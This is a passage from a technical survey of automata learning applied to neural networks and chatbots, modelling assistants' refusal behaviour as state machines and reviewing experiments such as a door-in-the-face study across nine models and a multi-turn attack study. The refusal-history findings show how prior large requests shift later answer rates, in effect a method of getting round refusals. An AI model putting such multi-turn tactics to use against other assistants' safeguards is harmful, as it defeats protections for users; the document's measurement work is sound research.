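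These run counts would be very expensive with a chatbot. The researchers tested accuracy on fast simulations and made L*MDP continue for at least 500 rounds, so they didn't try to find the smallest sufficient sample. The proof guarantees success only as the number of samples grows without limit, so it doesn't establish how many conversations are enough.

### Two refusals with the same label

L*MDP and IoAlergia both assume that the MDP is deterministic, which means that the current state, the input and the visible output together determine the next state. The replies can still be unpredictable. If an input can lead from the same state to two different states, those two states must have different labels. The assistant in the example meets this condition because a refusal always leads to G and an answer always leads to P.

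Mao and colleagues tested what happens when a system breaks the condition. They built a slot machine with two kinds of bar symbol on the second reel, which look the same but lead to different odds on the other reels. The third reel shows a bar 30% of the time after one kind and 5% of the time after the other. IoAlergia could not distinguish the two kinds. For a game with four spins, it learned 437 states instead of 510. After bars on the first two reels, the true chance of a third could be as high as 30%, but in the learned models it was between 3% and 7%. The models still estimated the overall chances of winning each prize well. A learned refusal policy could likewise predict the average refusal rate well but be badly wrong about particular conversations.

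Refusals could easily break the condition. In an invented example, half of the assistant's first refusals are flat and half invite the user to explain the purpose of the request. The judge labels both "refused". The user then gives a professional context and repeats the request. The assistant refuses the repeated request 95% of the time after a flat refusal and 15% of the time after one that invited an explanation.

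A learner given only the labels estimates a refusal rate of 55%, which is not the true rate in either case. If the assistant refuses the repeated request, the first refusal was probably flat, and the chance of another refusal rises to 84%. If it answers, the chance falls to 19%. Each further reply changes the prediction, so the traces fall into infinitely many classes, and no finite deterministic MDP can reproduce this behaviour exactly, even though the assistant has only a few states.

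Merging two reply labels is harmless for a deterministic Mealy machine. But when replies are random, the label may be the only evidence of which state the assistant has entered, so merging can make the machine wrong. A separate label such as "clarify", which Jordan's judges used, would solve the problem in this example, but extra labels also add noise. In Larsen's experiment, counting partial replies as refusals reduced the average share of requests that changed label from 24.9% to 11.4%.

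The experimenter can test the condition with saved transcripts. Two transcripts with the same messages and labels but different refusal texts should lead to the same refusal rate on the next request. The experimenter can continue each transcript many times and compare the rates with Alergia's test. If the rates differ, the labels leave out something that affects later replies, and reading the two refusals may show what it is.

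Another approach allows hidden states. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) starts from a guessed machine with a chosen number of states. For each observed run, the algorithm computes how likely the system was to be in each state at each step. It then uses these probabilities to update the machine, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The same output can lead to several states, so this approach doesn't need the deterministic condition.

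Their active version chooses inputs it has rarely tried in the states the system is probably in. On the small robot map, it used 1,200 runs, compared with 391,530 for L*MDP. The resulting machine had 19 states instead of 35 and a distance of 0.364, which is better than IoAlergia's but much worse than L*MDP's. A serious weakness of the method is that observing a run doesn't correct the current machine if the machine gives that run zero probability. An experimenter could avoid this by starting with a small positive probability for every reply and next state.

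### What repetition costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many conversations an experiment needs. To estimate one refusal probability to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, the number is

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 184.4,

which means 185 conversations. For the policy with ten states and 12 message categories, the query limit for L# was 1,486. If all 1,486 estimates must be within ±0.1 at the same time with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability only 0.05/1,486. The number of conversations per query then rises to 550, and the total is about 817,000.

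This illustration is pessimistic because L# usually needs far fewer queries than its limit, perhaps 120 to 480 for this policy, and because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a refusal rate near 50%. If the assistant refuses 98 times in a row, that is enough to show, at the same strict confidence level, that the rate is at least 90%.

The learner also mainly has to determine whether two rates differ, so it doesn't need a precise estimate for every query. With α = 0.05/1,486, observed rates of 95% and 5% differ significantly under Alergia's test after 28 conversations each. An adaptive experiment can therefore start with small samples and repeat only the queries that remain unclear. If three quarters of the 1,486 queries need 28 conversations each and the rest need 550, the total falls to about 235,000 conversations, or to about 76,000 if there are only 480 queries. The three-quarters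 share is an assumption, but it is close to the average share of requests that never changed label in Larsen's experiment.

In adaptive sampling, an experimenter who applies the test after every conversation and stops at the first difference has many chances to find a false one. It is safer to plan a few checks in advance and divide α among them. With three checks, the largest sample rises only from 550 to 605.

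Parts of the learning could also take more work than calculated here, because the limit of 1,486 applies to deterministic systems. With random replies, each message can lead to a different state for each label, so there are more traces to investigate, and some of them will be rare.

If the interface allows it, lowering the temperature reduces the need for repetition. However, the learned machine would then describe the assistant only at that temperature, and ordinary users may be talking to it at another.

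### Errors that repetition doesn't correct

If a judge always mislabels a certain kind of polite refusal as "partial", relabelling the reply 100 times gives the same wrong label 100 times. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) defines an error as persistent if the most likely answer to a query is wrong. Repeating such a query makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

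Their experiments use a language model as the teacher, which answers questions about a given rule and can be wrong. For example, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times each, and for several numbers it was wrong more than half the time. They call this kind of teacher probabilistic, meaning that its answers to membership queries may be wrong but its answers to equivalence queries are always right. In a refusal experiment, the learner is studying the assistant's own behaviour, so the assistant's replies can't be false in this sense, and persistent errors would come mainly from the judge.

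The CAPAL algorithm learns yes-or-no automata. To test whether two histories differ, it counts how often their labels disagree over many suffixes, rather than relying on a single label. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the labels of two equivalent histories will disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of the suffixes, which is 18% when η is 10%. CAPAL separates two histories only if their labels disagree more often than this by a margin that shrinks as the number of suffixes grows.

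This protects against scattered errors, but it can miss states that rarely affect the responses. In the assistant from the L* example, states N and G respond differently to only one of the nine two-message suffixes, c r. With 10% of labels wrong, the expected disagreement would be 18% if the two states were identical, and this one difference would raise it to only about 25%. At α = 0.05, CAPAL would need more than 360 suffixes with a similar share of differences for its margin to be small enough to separate N and G. With fewer suffixes, it would depend on counterexamples to separate them.

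Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL on automata with 2 to 50 states, using GPT-4o as the teacher with several kinds of prompt. They compared it with L* and with LearnAnyway, a 1997 method that uses counterexamples to correct suspected mistakes. These are the shares of automata that each method learned exactly:

| Teacher's error rate | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
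| 6.8% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| 4.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| 4.4% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| 1.3% | 67.8% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

CAPAL did best in four of the five settings, but reducing the errors helped more than changing the algorithm. The error rate was lowest when the language model wrote a program for each rule once and the program answered all the queries. A program could also assign some refusal labels, for example by checking for the status code that marks a classifier's refusal.

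CAPAL keeps the first label it receives for each query. *CEDAR* (2026), which uses CAPAL to learn automata for agents that follow instructions in plain language, also keeps the first label and never asks for another. This saves work if repeating the query would return the same error. But if a chatbot refuses at random, this method would permanently record one chance reply. An experimenter would first have to repeat the conversations to estimate the refusal rates, and then deal separately with the judge's consistent mistakes.

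CAPAL also relies on correct counterexamples, which nobody can guarantee for a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tested it with an equivalence query that missed an existing counterexample up to 10% of the time. CAPAL typically still learned the right automaton in 80% to 95% of runs, and repeating the query up to four times raised this to nearly 100%. But these failures were independent. If the same judge labels both the learning conversations and the tests, it will make the same mistake in both, and more tests won't reveal it.

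A second judge can expose some of these mistakes. Larsen's two judges disagreed on 3,813 of 35,005 replies, so a person who settled only the disagreements would have to read about 11% of the replies. To find errors that both judges made, the person would also have to read a random sample of the other replies.

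## Neural networks and language models as the system being learned

A programmer who writes a TLS server has a state machine in mind, even if the finished program deviates from it. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so nobody designs its states. Researchers have still used L* on trained networks since 2018. Most of these networks were small, and the researchers often knew which rule the network was meant to learn, so they could compare the learned state machine with both the rule and the network.

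### Looking inside a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, a list of dozens or hundreds of numbers, and a classifier uses the final state to accept or reject the sequence. The network is already a kind of state machine, but it has too many possible states to list.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, used the network itself as the teacher for L*. To answer a membership query, they ran the network on the sequence. For the equivalence query, they divided the network's state space into regions and treated each region as one state. This gave them a rough finite machine to compare with the one L* had proposed. Their program explored the two machines in parallel and looked for two kinds of conflict:

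- The network and the proposed machine classify a sequence differently. The sequence is a counterexample, and L* resumes.
- Two sequences w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine. Those states have a distinguishing suffix s, so the program runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the proposed machine is wrong about either, L* gets a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region is too large, and the program splits it.

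The search ends when the two machines agree. This doesn't prove they match the network, because both may be wrong about the same sequence.

Looking inside the network makes counterexamples much easier to find. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to accept sequences of letters and parentheses only if the parentheses balanced. L* produced machines that handled nesting up to some depth, so each new counterexample was usually a balanced sequence with deeper nesting, which random sampling rarely produces. After 400 seconds of random tests, the learned machines were correct to depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other. When the search used the regions instead, both machines were correct to depth 8. A chatbot's developer could try something similar, but an outsider can only run tests.

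### Errors that test sets missed

The parentheses networks correctly classified all their training sequences and at least 99.9% of a separate test set. The extraction still found an unbalanced sequence that one of them accepted. Another network, which learned to recognize simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. The extraction quickly found strings that this network misclassified, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new errors in 400 seconds.

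Weiss and colleagues could not extract a useful machine from the email network. After 178 seconds, L* constructed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. L* has to reproduce every irregularity it observes, so it can extract a huge machine from a network that has learned a simple rule imperfectly. One group of networks learned languages that need ten states, but averaged only 91% accuracy. The machines extracted from them had 68 states on average and still disagreed with the networks on about 12% of long sequences. The machines extracted from larger networks that learned the same languages perfectly had exactly ten states. An assistant's refusals probably have irregularities too, so some states of a learned policy may not correspond to anything a reviewer would call a rule.

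Weak testing causes the opposite mistake. The researchers normally started with a fairly fine division into regions and added some random tests. Without these precautions, the program usually accepted the first machine L* proposed. For languages that need five states, these machines had about two and agreed with the networks on only 63% to 75% of sequences.

### Transformers and long sequences

Chatbots use transformers, which can draw directly on all the earlier symbols at each step and so don't pass a single state from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) deals with this by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracting an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the automaton then reflects the recurrent network's states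 rather than the transformer's. They instead divide up the transformer's own activations just before its output layer. Their method produces Moore machines, which resemble Mealy machines but attach each output to a state.

They trained three small one-layer transformers on each of seven simple languages, using sequences of 32 symbols. For six of the languages, the extraction recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs, each time in less than a second.

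The seventh language, Parity, requires tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The transformers managed this only for sequences shorter than those in training. The extraction still returned the correct two-state machine in two of three runs, because it had checked only short sequences. Near the end of sequences of 100 symbols, the extracted machines matched the transformers' own outputs 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. A machine learned from five-turn conversations could likewise be correct for all of them but no longer useful after fifty turns.

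An extracted machine that accurately reproduces a network's behavior can also show that the network has learned the wrong rule. In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences that belonged to the language. For the language of sequences containing only ones, the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly but lacked the rejecting state, which no training sequence reached.

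### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the organisers of the TAYSIR competition gave participants 21 trained networks, two of them transformers, and asked for simpler models that behaved the same way. Half of the score depended on agreement with the network and the rest on memory and computing time (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). Seven teams submitted models.

The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), treated the networks as black boxes, although the rules allowed participants to look inside. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* describes how they used L* and a related algorithm, KV. They tested each proposed machine against the network, and their tests included the validation sequences that the organisers had supplied. KV proposes a new machine for every state it finds, so they could stop it after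 a set number of rounds if the network didn't seem to have a finite machine. These are some of their results for networks that accept or reject sequences:

| Task | Network | Training data | States | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | transformer | artificial language, 64 symbols | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | recurrent | artificial language, 16 symbols | 8 | 0% |
| 6 | recurrent | artificial language, 64 symbols | 18 | 0.002% |
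| 1 | recurrent | artificial language, 4 symbols | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 8 | recurrent | protein sequences | no useful machine | 32.7% |

The number of states in the learned machine depended on how thoroughly the winners tested it. In task 2, stronger tests led to a machine with ten states instead of eight, though the smaller one made no errors in the competition. In task 6, the winners found many counterexamples to the 18-state machine, and it grew substantially.

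In Task 1, the 7,708-state machine matched the network on all 10,000 validation sequences, but Muškardin and colleagues had also used those sequences as tests during learning. On new sequences, it was wrong 7.5% of the time. The held-out conversations for evaluating a learned refusal policy must therefore exclude any that the learner used as tests. The network had learned its artificial language with 99.8% accuracy, so the automaton that defined the language would presumably have predicted the network's behaviour far better than the learned machine did. An exact learner can't return that automaton, because its model must reproduce every exception it observes.

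The other ten networks were language models, which output probabilities. The winners sorted the probabilities they had observed, divided them into 10 to 200 groups, and used the groups as output labels. Their machines had 55 to 1,412 states and got the best score on nine of the ten tasks. The largest machine, learned from the transformer, had an error only 28% lower than the organisers' simple baseline.

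### A probabilistic automaton of GPT-2

The closest precedent for learning a language model's behaviour in this way is *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, by Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024). They studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and adapted an algorithm from *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023).

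The algorithm learns a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA. This consists of a finite set of states Q, a starting state and two functions:

- π: Q → Δ(Σ ∪ {$}) gives each state a probability distribution over the next symbol, where Σ is the alphabet and $ means that the text ends.
- τ: Q × Σ → Q gives the next state for each state and symbol.

Unlike a Markov decision process, a PDFA has no separate inputs. It draws a symbol at random, and that symbol determines the next state.

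GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far too many for the learner, so the researchers restricted its output with a second automaton, called a guide. At each point, the guide lists the symbols that may come next. The program sets the probability of every other symbol to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The learner never queries continuations with zero probability. On randomly generated automata with 1,000 states, this made the learner about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

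In one experiment, the guide allowed only sentences that began "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and ended with one of ten fields. The program kept just the two most probable options at each point. For the man, these were medicine (57%) and engineering (43%), and for the woman, medicine (65%) and business (35%). The results were different when the researchers changed how the program split text into tokens. When "medicine" was three tokens instead of one, art came first for both, at 72% for the man and 80% for the woman. This is the mapper problem again, since the same symbol stood for different text.

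The other experiments concerned numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers gave the learner 30 seconds when the guide allowed only single digits, and 300 seconds when it allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens. They then drew 10,000 numbers from each learned automaton and 10,000 from GPT-2 under the same guide. For single digits, three statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. For numeric tokens, the automaton reproduced the distribution of the first digit, but finer comparisons showed clear differences. These automata were quick to learn, but the paper doesn't report how many states they had.

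### When two distributions count as the same

GPT-2 almost never gives exactly the same probabilities after two different histories, so the learner needs a rule for treating similar distributions as equal. Carrasco and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions are equivalent if the same symbols have zero probability in both and, for every other symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. Two possible histories share a state if their distributions are equivalent after every continuation that is possible for both. In the number experiments, κ was 100, so each interval was one percentage point wide.

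Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) show in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* that merging distributions whose probabilities differ by less than some tolerance causes the same trouble as Alergia's test did with refusal rates of 60%, 75% and 90%. Suppose a symbol has probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three states, and the tolerance is 0.15. The learner can group 0.5 with either neighbour or keep all three apart, and in their example the result has two or three states depending on that choice.

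Fixed intervals make the grouping unique, because two values in the same interval as a third are also in the same interval as each other. The paper proves that the algorithm finishes and returns the smallest automaton if the histories fall into finitely many classes. If there are infinitely many classes, it may never finish.

The disadvantage is that the boundaries are arbitrary. With ten intervals, two histories with refusal rates of 89% and 91% would be in different states, while two with rates of 91% and 99% could be in the same one. This may be acceptable when the learner can read exact probabilities. When the experimenter estimates the rate from sampled replies, a history whose true rate is close to a boundary could land on either side with each new estimate.

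### What a small machine describes

A learned automaton of a restricted language model may be small because the model itself needs only a few states, or because the guide leaves it few choices. In the experiment with men and women, the guide alone is enough to explain a small automaton. Two subjects and ten fields make only 20 complete sentences, so any language model, even one with random weights, would give a small automaton.

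If a model gave the same probabilities after every history, the combined automaton would need no more states than the guide. Any additional states must come from differences in how the model treats histories.

Separate states are also stronger evidence about the model than merged ones. If the guide allows the same symbols after two histories but the restricted probabilities differ, GPT-2's original probabilities must differ too, because restricting and rescaling equal distributions in the same way would leave them equal. The different fields for men and women therefore reflect a difference in GPT-2's own probabilities, at least for that way of splitting the text. But if two histories share a state, GPT-2 may still treat them differently once it can use other words. For example, it might continue two texts with the same digits when limited to digits, but with entirely different sentences when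 it isn't.

The number experiments give some evidence that the restriction matters. When the guide allowed 994 tokens instead of ten digits, the fit was worse, even though the learner had ten times as long. But a larger alphabet also slows learning, so the learner may just have run out of time. A better test would use several guides with one model, and one guide with several models, including an untrained one. If the number of states changed with the guide but hardly at all with the model, the small size would be due to the guide.

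TAYSIR provides evidence that some networks have small state machines. The learner could send any sequence from the network's full alphabet, and it still extracted machines with at most nine states from five of the networks. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looks inside transformers and reports that those that handle longer inputs well often rely on small programs that people can read. But these models were trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, which have simple solutions, while a chat assistant learns from a much wider range of text.

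In a refusal experiment, the list of scripted messages serves as the guide. If the assistant refuses the same request at clearly different rates after two histories, that difference holds regardless of what else is on the list. But a finding that three states are enough applies only to the listed messages, since a new kind of message could reveal a fourth state.

### From tokens to turns

The GPT-2 learner can read the probability of every allowed symbol directly, but an experimenter with a chatbot usually has to estimate refusal rates from repeated conversations. When κ is 100, half the width of an interval is half a percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one rate to within that margin takes about 74,000 conversations. When κ is 10, the margin is five percentage points and the estimate takes 738 conversations.

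Access to token probabilities would be of limited help in estimating the refusal rate. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that the judge would label as refused, and an assistant can word a refusal in very many ways. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of only one particular reply, so sampling is still the practical way to estimate the rate.

The merging rule would also need to change. A PDFA describes a single string, whereas a conversation alternates between messages that the experimenter chooses and replies that the assistant generates. The next words after a conversation about medication will differ from those after one about gardening, even if the assistant would refuse the same requests in both. A learner that compared next-token probabilities would therefore put these histories in different states. To learn a refusal policy, it should compare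 only the probabilities of the reply labels, as L*MDP does.

Alphabet size is less of an obstacle, since 12 message categories are far fewer than 994 tokens. The harder problem is that each message category covers many different sentences, unlike a token, which always stands for the same text.

Later work offers two ways to avoid estimating exact probabilities for a finite set of states. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, learn which continuations a model allows, ignoring those with very low probability. They prove that membership queries alone can't identify the automaton in polynomial time, even if each answer also lists the possible next symbols. Their extension of L* efficiently learns an approximately correct automaton with a language model as the teacher. A refusal experiment would similarly test whether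 the assistant ever answers a request after a given history. If it refuses 59 times in a row, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that it answers less than 5% of the time.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) replaces finite states with a numerical summary of each history. The summary comes from a table with a row for each history and columns for the possible continuations, filled with the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities. If the table has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows, so d numbers are enough to summarize a history. This could suit an assistant whose refusals become gradually less likely as the topic changes. However, the method needs approximate values for these logarithms, which many chatbots don't provide, and it wouldn't give a reviewer a diagram to follow.

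## Seventeen chatbots and nine models tested on what an earlier refusal changes

A refusal stays in the transcript, so it can affect every later reply. To measure the effect, an experimenter has to ask the same question after different histories. Jordan cites a 2025 study of multi-turn attacks on chatbots, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. But chatbots probably refuse the worst requests in their first reply, so differences between the requests may explain much of the gap. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* has a similar weakness because it describes a single long dialogue without a comparison.

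Jordan's own experiment, published in September 2026, avoids this problem and is the best direct evidence that history matters.

### The same question after four histories

The experiment tests what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they want granted. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the small request after refusing a large one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the small one.

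Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 60 small requests are the questions about institutions mentioned earlier, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its long-standing problems. The larger version of that one demands a ranking of every agency. Each model received the small request after one of four histories:

- no earlier messages
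- a harmless question about the same kind of institution, such as what services advertising agencies offer
- the larger version of the same request
- the larger version of a request on another topic

The model wrote its own first reply, which stayed in the transcript. Every question ran ten times after each history, which gives 600 conversations per model and history. These are the percentages of small requests that the models answered, according to both judges:

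| Model | No history | Harmless question | Larger version | Unrelated large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | 13.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
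| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from a second comparison, for which Jordan remeasured the "no history" and "larger version" conditions. The new figures were within about two points of the old ones.

The larger request more than doubled Opus 5's rate of answering but almost stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from answering. The two models answered about equally often without any history, so their baseline rates don't explain the difference.

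The harmless question lowered the rate on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, so the choice of baseline matters. The larger request seems to raise Haiku 4.5's rate from 0.3% to 13.8% when compared with the harmless question, but it cuts the rate by more than half when compared with no history.

### An observation table with four rows

We can read these results as an observation table like those L*MDP uses, with each history as a row and the small request as the only column.

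Alergia's test can decide whether two rows differ. *FlexFringe* (2022) and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) both describe software that still uses this test, or a close relative, to decide which states to merge. At α = 0.05 and with 600 conversations per history, the test finds a difference only when the observed rates are more than 11.1 points apart. It therefore separates "no history" from "larger version" on seven of the nine models, all except GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

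Dividing α by nine to account for the nine comparisons raises the required gap to 14.0 points, and Opus 4.8 then falls short with 13.7. Mao and colleagues point out that a stricter setting like this produces a smaller machine because the learner merges more states.

If we treat each kind of request as one symbol, comparing all the rows gives the minimum number of states each model needs. Opus 5 needs at least four, because all of its rows differ. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini need at least three, and the other four models need at least two, so the one-state baseline fails for every model.

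Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely answers after any of the three first messages, so it has one state for a new conversation and apparently another for any conversation already under way. GPT-5.6 Sol follows the same pattern at higher rates. Testing Gemini only with and without an earlier refusal would suggest that refusing makes it more cautious, but a question about advertising services has the same effect.

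GPT-5 mini answers at similar rates with no history and after the larger request, but it might react differently to a second small request. Testing that would require another column.

### Too few repeats for a single question

On Opus 5, the true effect of the larger request varies across questions with a standard deviation of 31.2 points, so the learner would ideally compare histories separately for each question.

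The experiment shows that the history matters on average, but ten repeats per history are too few to determine the states for individual questions. With ten repeats, Alergia's test treats two histories as different only if there is a gap of 86 points, so the model would have to answer at least nine more times out of ten after one history than after the other. Fisher's exact test, which is less conservative, needs a difference of five or six answers. Even for an effect as large as the Opus 5 average, 36.5 points, Alergia's test would need at least 56 repeats per history. With 60 questions and four histories, that makes 13,440 conversations for one model.

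The 600 conversations behind the averages are clustered by question. Alergia's test requires the conversations to be independent but allows their answer rates to differ, so the result is valid for these 60 questions but doesn't necessarily extend to others of the same kind.

Jordan deals with this by resampling the questions. A program draws 60 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average effect. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The interval is 28.2 to 45.0 points for Opus 5 and 4.8 to 22.7 points for Opus 4.8. Jordan also uses a significance test that treats each question as one unit and, after correcting for nine comparisons, finds an effect on the same seven models.

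### Sorting the conversations by the first reply

The "larger version" row is named for what the user sent, but the models did not always refuse it. Opus 5 clearly refused in only 57.5% of these conversations. In the others, it usually answered in part or in full. Jordan read 15 of its first replies and found four that contained the complete ranking.

This matters because L*MDP treats the replies as part of the history. Opus 5 answered the small request 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and 97% to 98% of the time after any other first reply. The 65.8% in the table averages over these two kinds of history, which a learner would put in separate states.

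A real refusal adds more than the 13 points measured over the 29.3% for a direct request. Opus 5 refused the large request more consistently for some questions than for others, and those seem to be the harder questions. When Jordan compared the clear refusals with direct requests for the same questions, the gain was 27.0 points if each conversation counted equally and 33.7 if each question did. For the six models that refused the large request at least 86% of the time, this correction changed the effect by no more than half a point.

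Refusals also differ in whether they end with an offer to do something else. Opus 5 made such an offer in 90.1% of its refusals and Haiku 4.5 in 66.2%. In a smaller sample, the small request succeeded much more often when the offer already covered it. This association disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one. Inserting the same refusal into saved transcripts, with and without an offer, and continuing the conversations would directly test whether the offer matters.

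### A remembered topic or a consistent reply

All nine models answered the small request more often after a related request than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. If their answers depended only on whether they had refused something earlier, the two rates would be the same. Alergia's test detects the difference on six models, and Jordan's test detects it on a seventh, Gemini 3 Flash. When Jordan kept only the conversations in which the model had declined the first request, the difference changed by at most 3.7 points.

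This is evidence for a remembered topic. A register automaton could represent it, but the effect would be the opposite of that in the invented policy in the section on registers, because here a match makes an answer more likely than a mismatch does. Even Haiku 4.5, which answers less often after the larger request than with no history, answers more often after a related refusal than after an unrelated one.

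Jordan prefers another explanation, in which the model stays consistent with its last reply. This would not require it to store a topic. If a model refuses to rank every advertising agency and explains that it has no objective basis for a ranking, it can then give a personal opinion without contradicting itself. But if it refuses to write something because the text would be harmful, the same objection applies to a shorter version.

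A change of subject might also explain part of the difference. The unrelated request is on a different topic from the small one, and the experiment has no condition in which the model first answers a harmless question on another topic. Without that condition, we can't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of refusing.

One way to test the consistency explanation is to keep the user's messages and replace the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with 2,973 conversations about tasks such as mathematics and programming. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But single replies sometimes had a larger effect. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one reply improved the result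 at least once. Rerunning a conversation can also change the outcome, so the researchers replayed some without edits.

In the refusal experiment, the same replacement would remove the position the model had taken. If the models still answered more often after the related request, the user's messages would have to be the cause, but if the difference disappeared, the model's own words would be the better explanation. The placeholder needs some care, because "Acknowledged" is an odd reply to a request for a ranking. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tells the model that the placeholders stand for earlier responses. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses the more natural "I have noted the question" and compares it with the original reply, the full conversation and no history.

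Another test would insert a harmless exchange between the refusal and the small request. The refusal's effect should then disappear if it depends only on the last reply, but persist if it comes from a stored topic. This test adds a column to the observation table for the continuation "harmless question, small request".

### Where the effect disappears

All 60 questions belong to one narrow family. Jordan chose them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once in four attempts. A secondary experiment used requests from public test sets that six of the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It covered 399 model-request pairs, with one conversation for each history.

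The larger request did not significantly raise the answer rate of any model. GPT-5 mini gained the most, 4.0 points, and Opus 5 lost 13.3. Opus 5 had only 30 requests in this experiment, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 33.3 points to a gain of 6.7, so the true effect could be zero. The harmless question no longer lowered the rates, but an unrelated refusal still did. Across the models, the answer rate was 9.5 points higher after the related request than after the unrelated one. This difference shrank when Jordan counted only conversations where the model had refused the first request.

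The type of request mattered much more than the conversation history. Most of the refused requests in the public test sets asked for something usable, such as code or instructions, whereas the 60 questions asked for opinions. After the rewriting described earlier turned usable requests into requests for explanations, the models answered 263 of 265 every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29 by chance.

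The direction of the effect also seems to depend on the kind of request. In a separate sample from six models, starting with a larger request raised the answer rate by 20.5 points for opinions and explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content. Each cell had only one conversation, so the sample establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. A state therefore can't be summarized as "more cautious" or "less cautious", and a learner should test each history with both kinds of request.

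Any state machine learned from these results would also cover only the refusals the models wrote themselves. In Jordan's initial screening of 7,664 prompts, Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, while Anthropic's classifier blocked another 794 prompts.

### How often a user can decline help

Jordan's histories contain at most one earlier exchange, so they can't show whether the number of earlier refusals affects a model's reply. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, studied longer conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person. The user then kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times. Here the user refuses rather than the chatbot, but the experiment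 raises the same question about states, namely whether the chatbot's next reply depends on how many times the user has declined.

The chatbots recommended help in all 2,550 conversations, almost always in the first reply. How long they kept recommending it after declines varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through an average of 0.01 declines, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth decline.

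A chatbot with a strict counter would continue through a fixed number of declines, n, and stop at the next. Its state machine would need a state for each number of declines from 0 to n, and another for having stopped. A chatbot with a constant chance of stopping would need only two states, "recommending" and "stopped", because its chance of stopping would be the same after five declines as after one.

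A chatbot that always continues through exactly five declines can have the same average as one with a constant chance of stopping. Their spread differs, because the first chatbot always stops at the same point.

### A counter or a constant chance

Suppose a chatbot continues after each decline with the same probability s. It then reaches the end of the script with probability s¹⁰, and the average number of declines it continues through is

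s + s² + … + s¹⁰.

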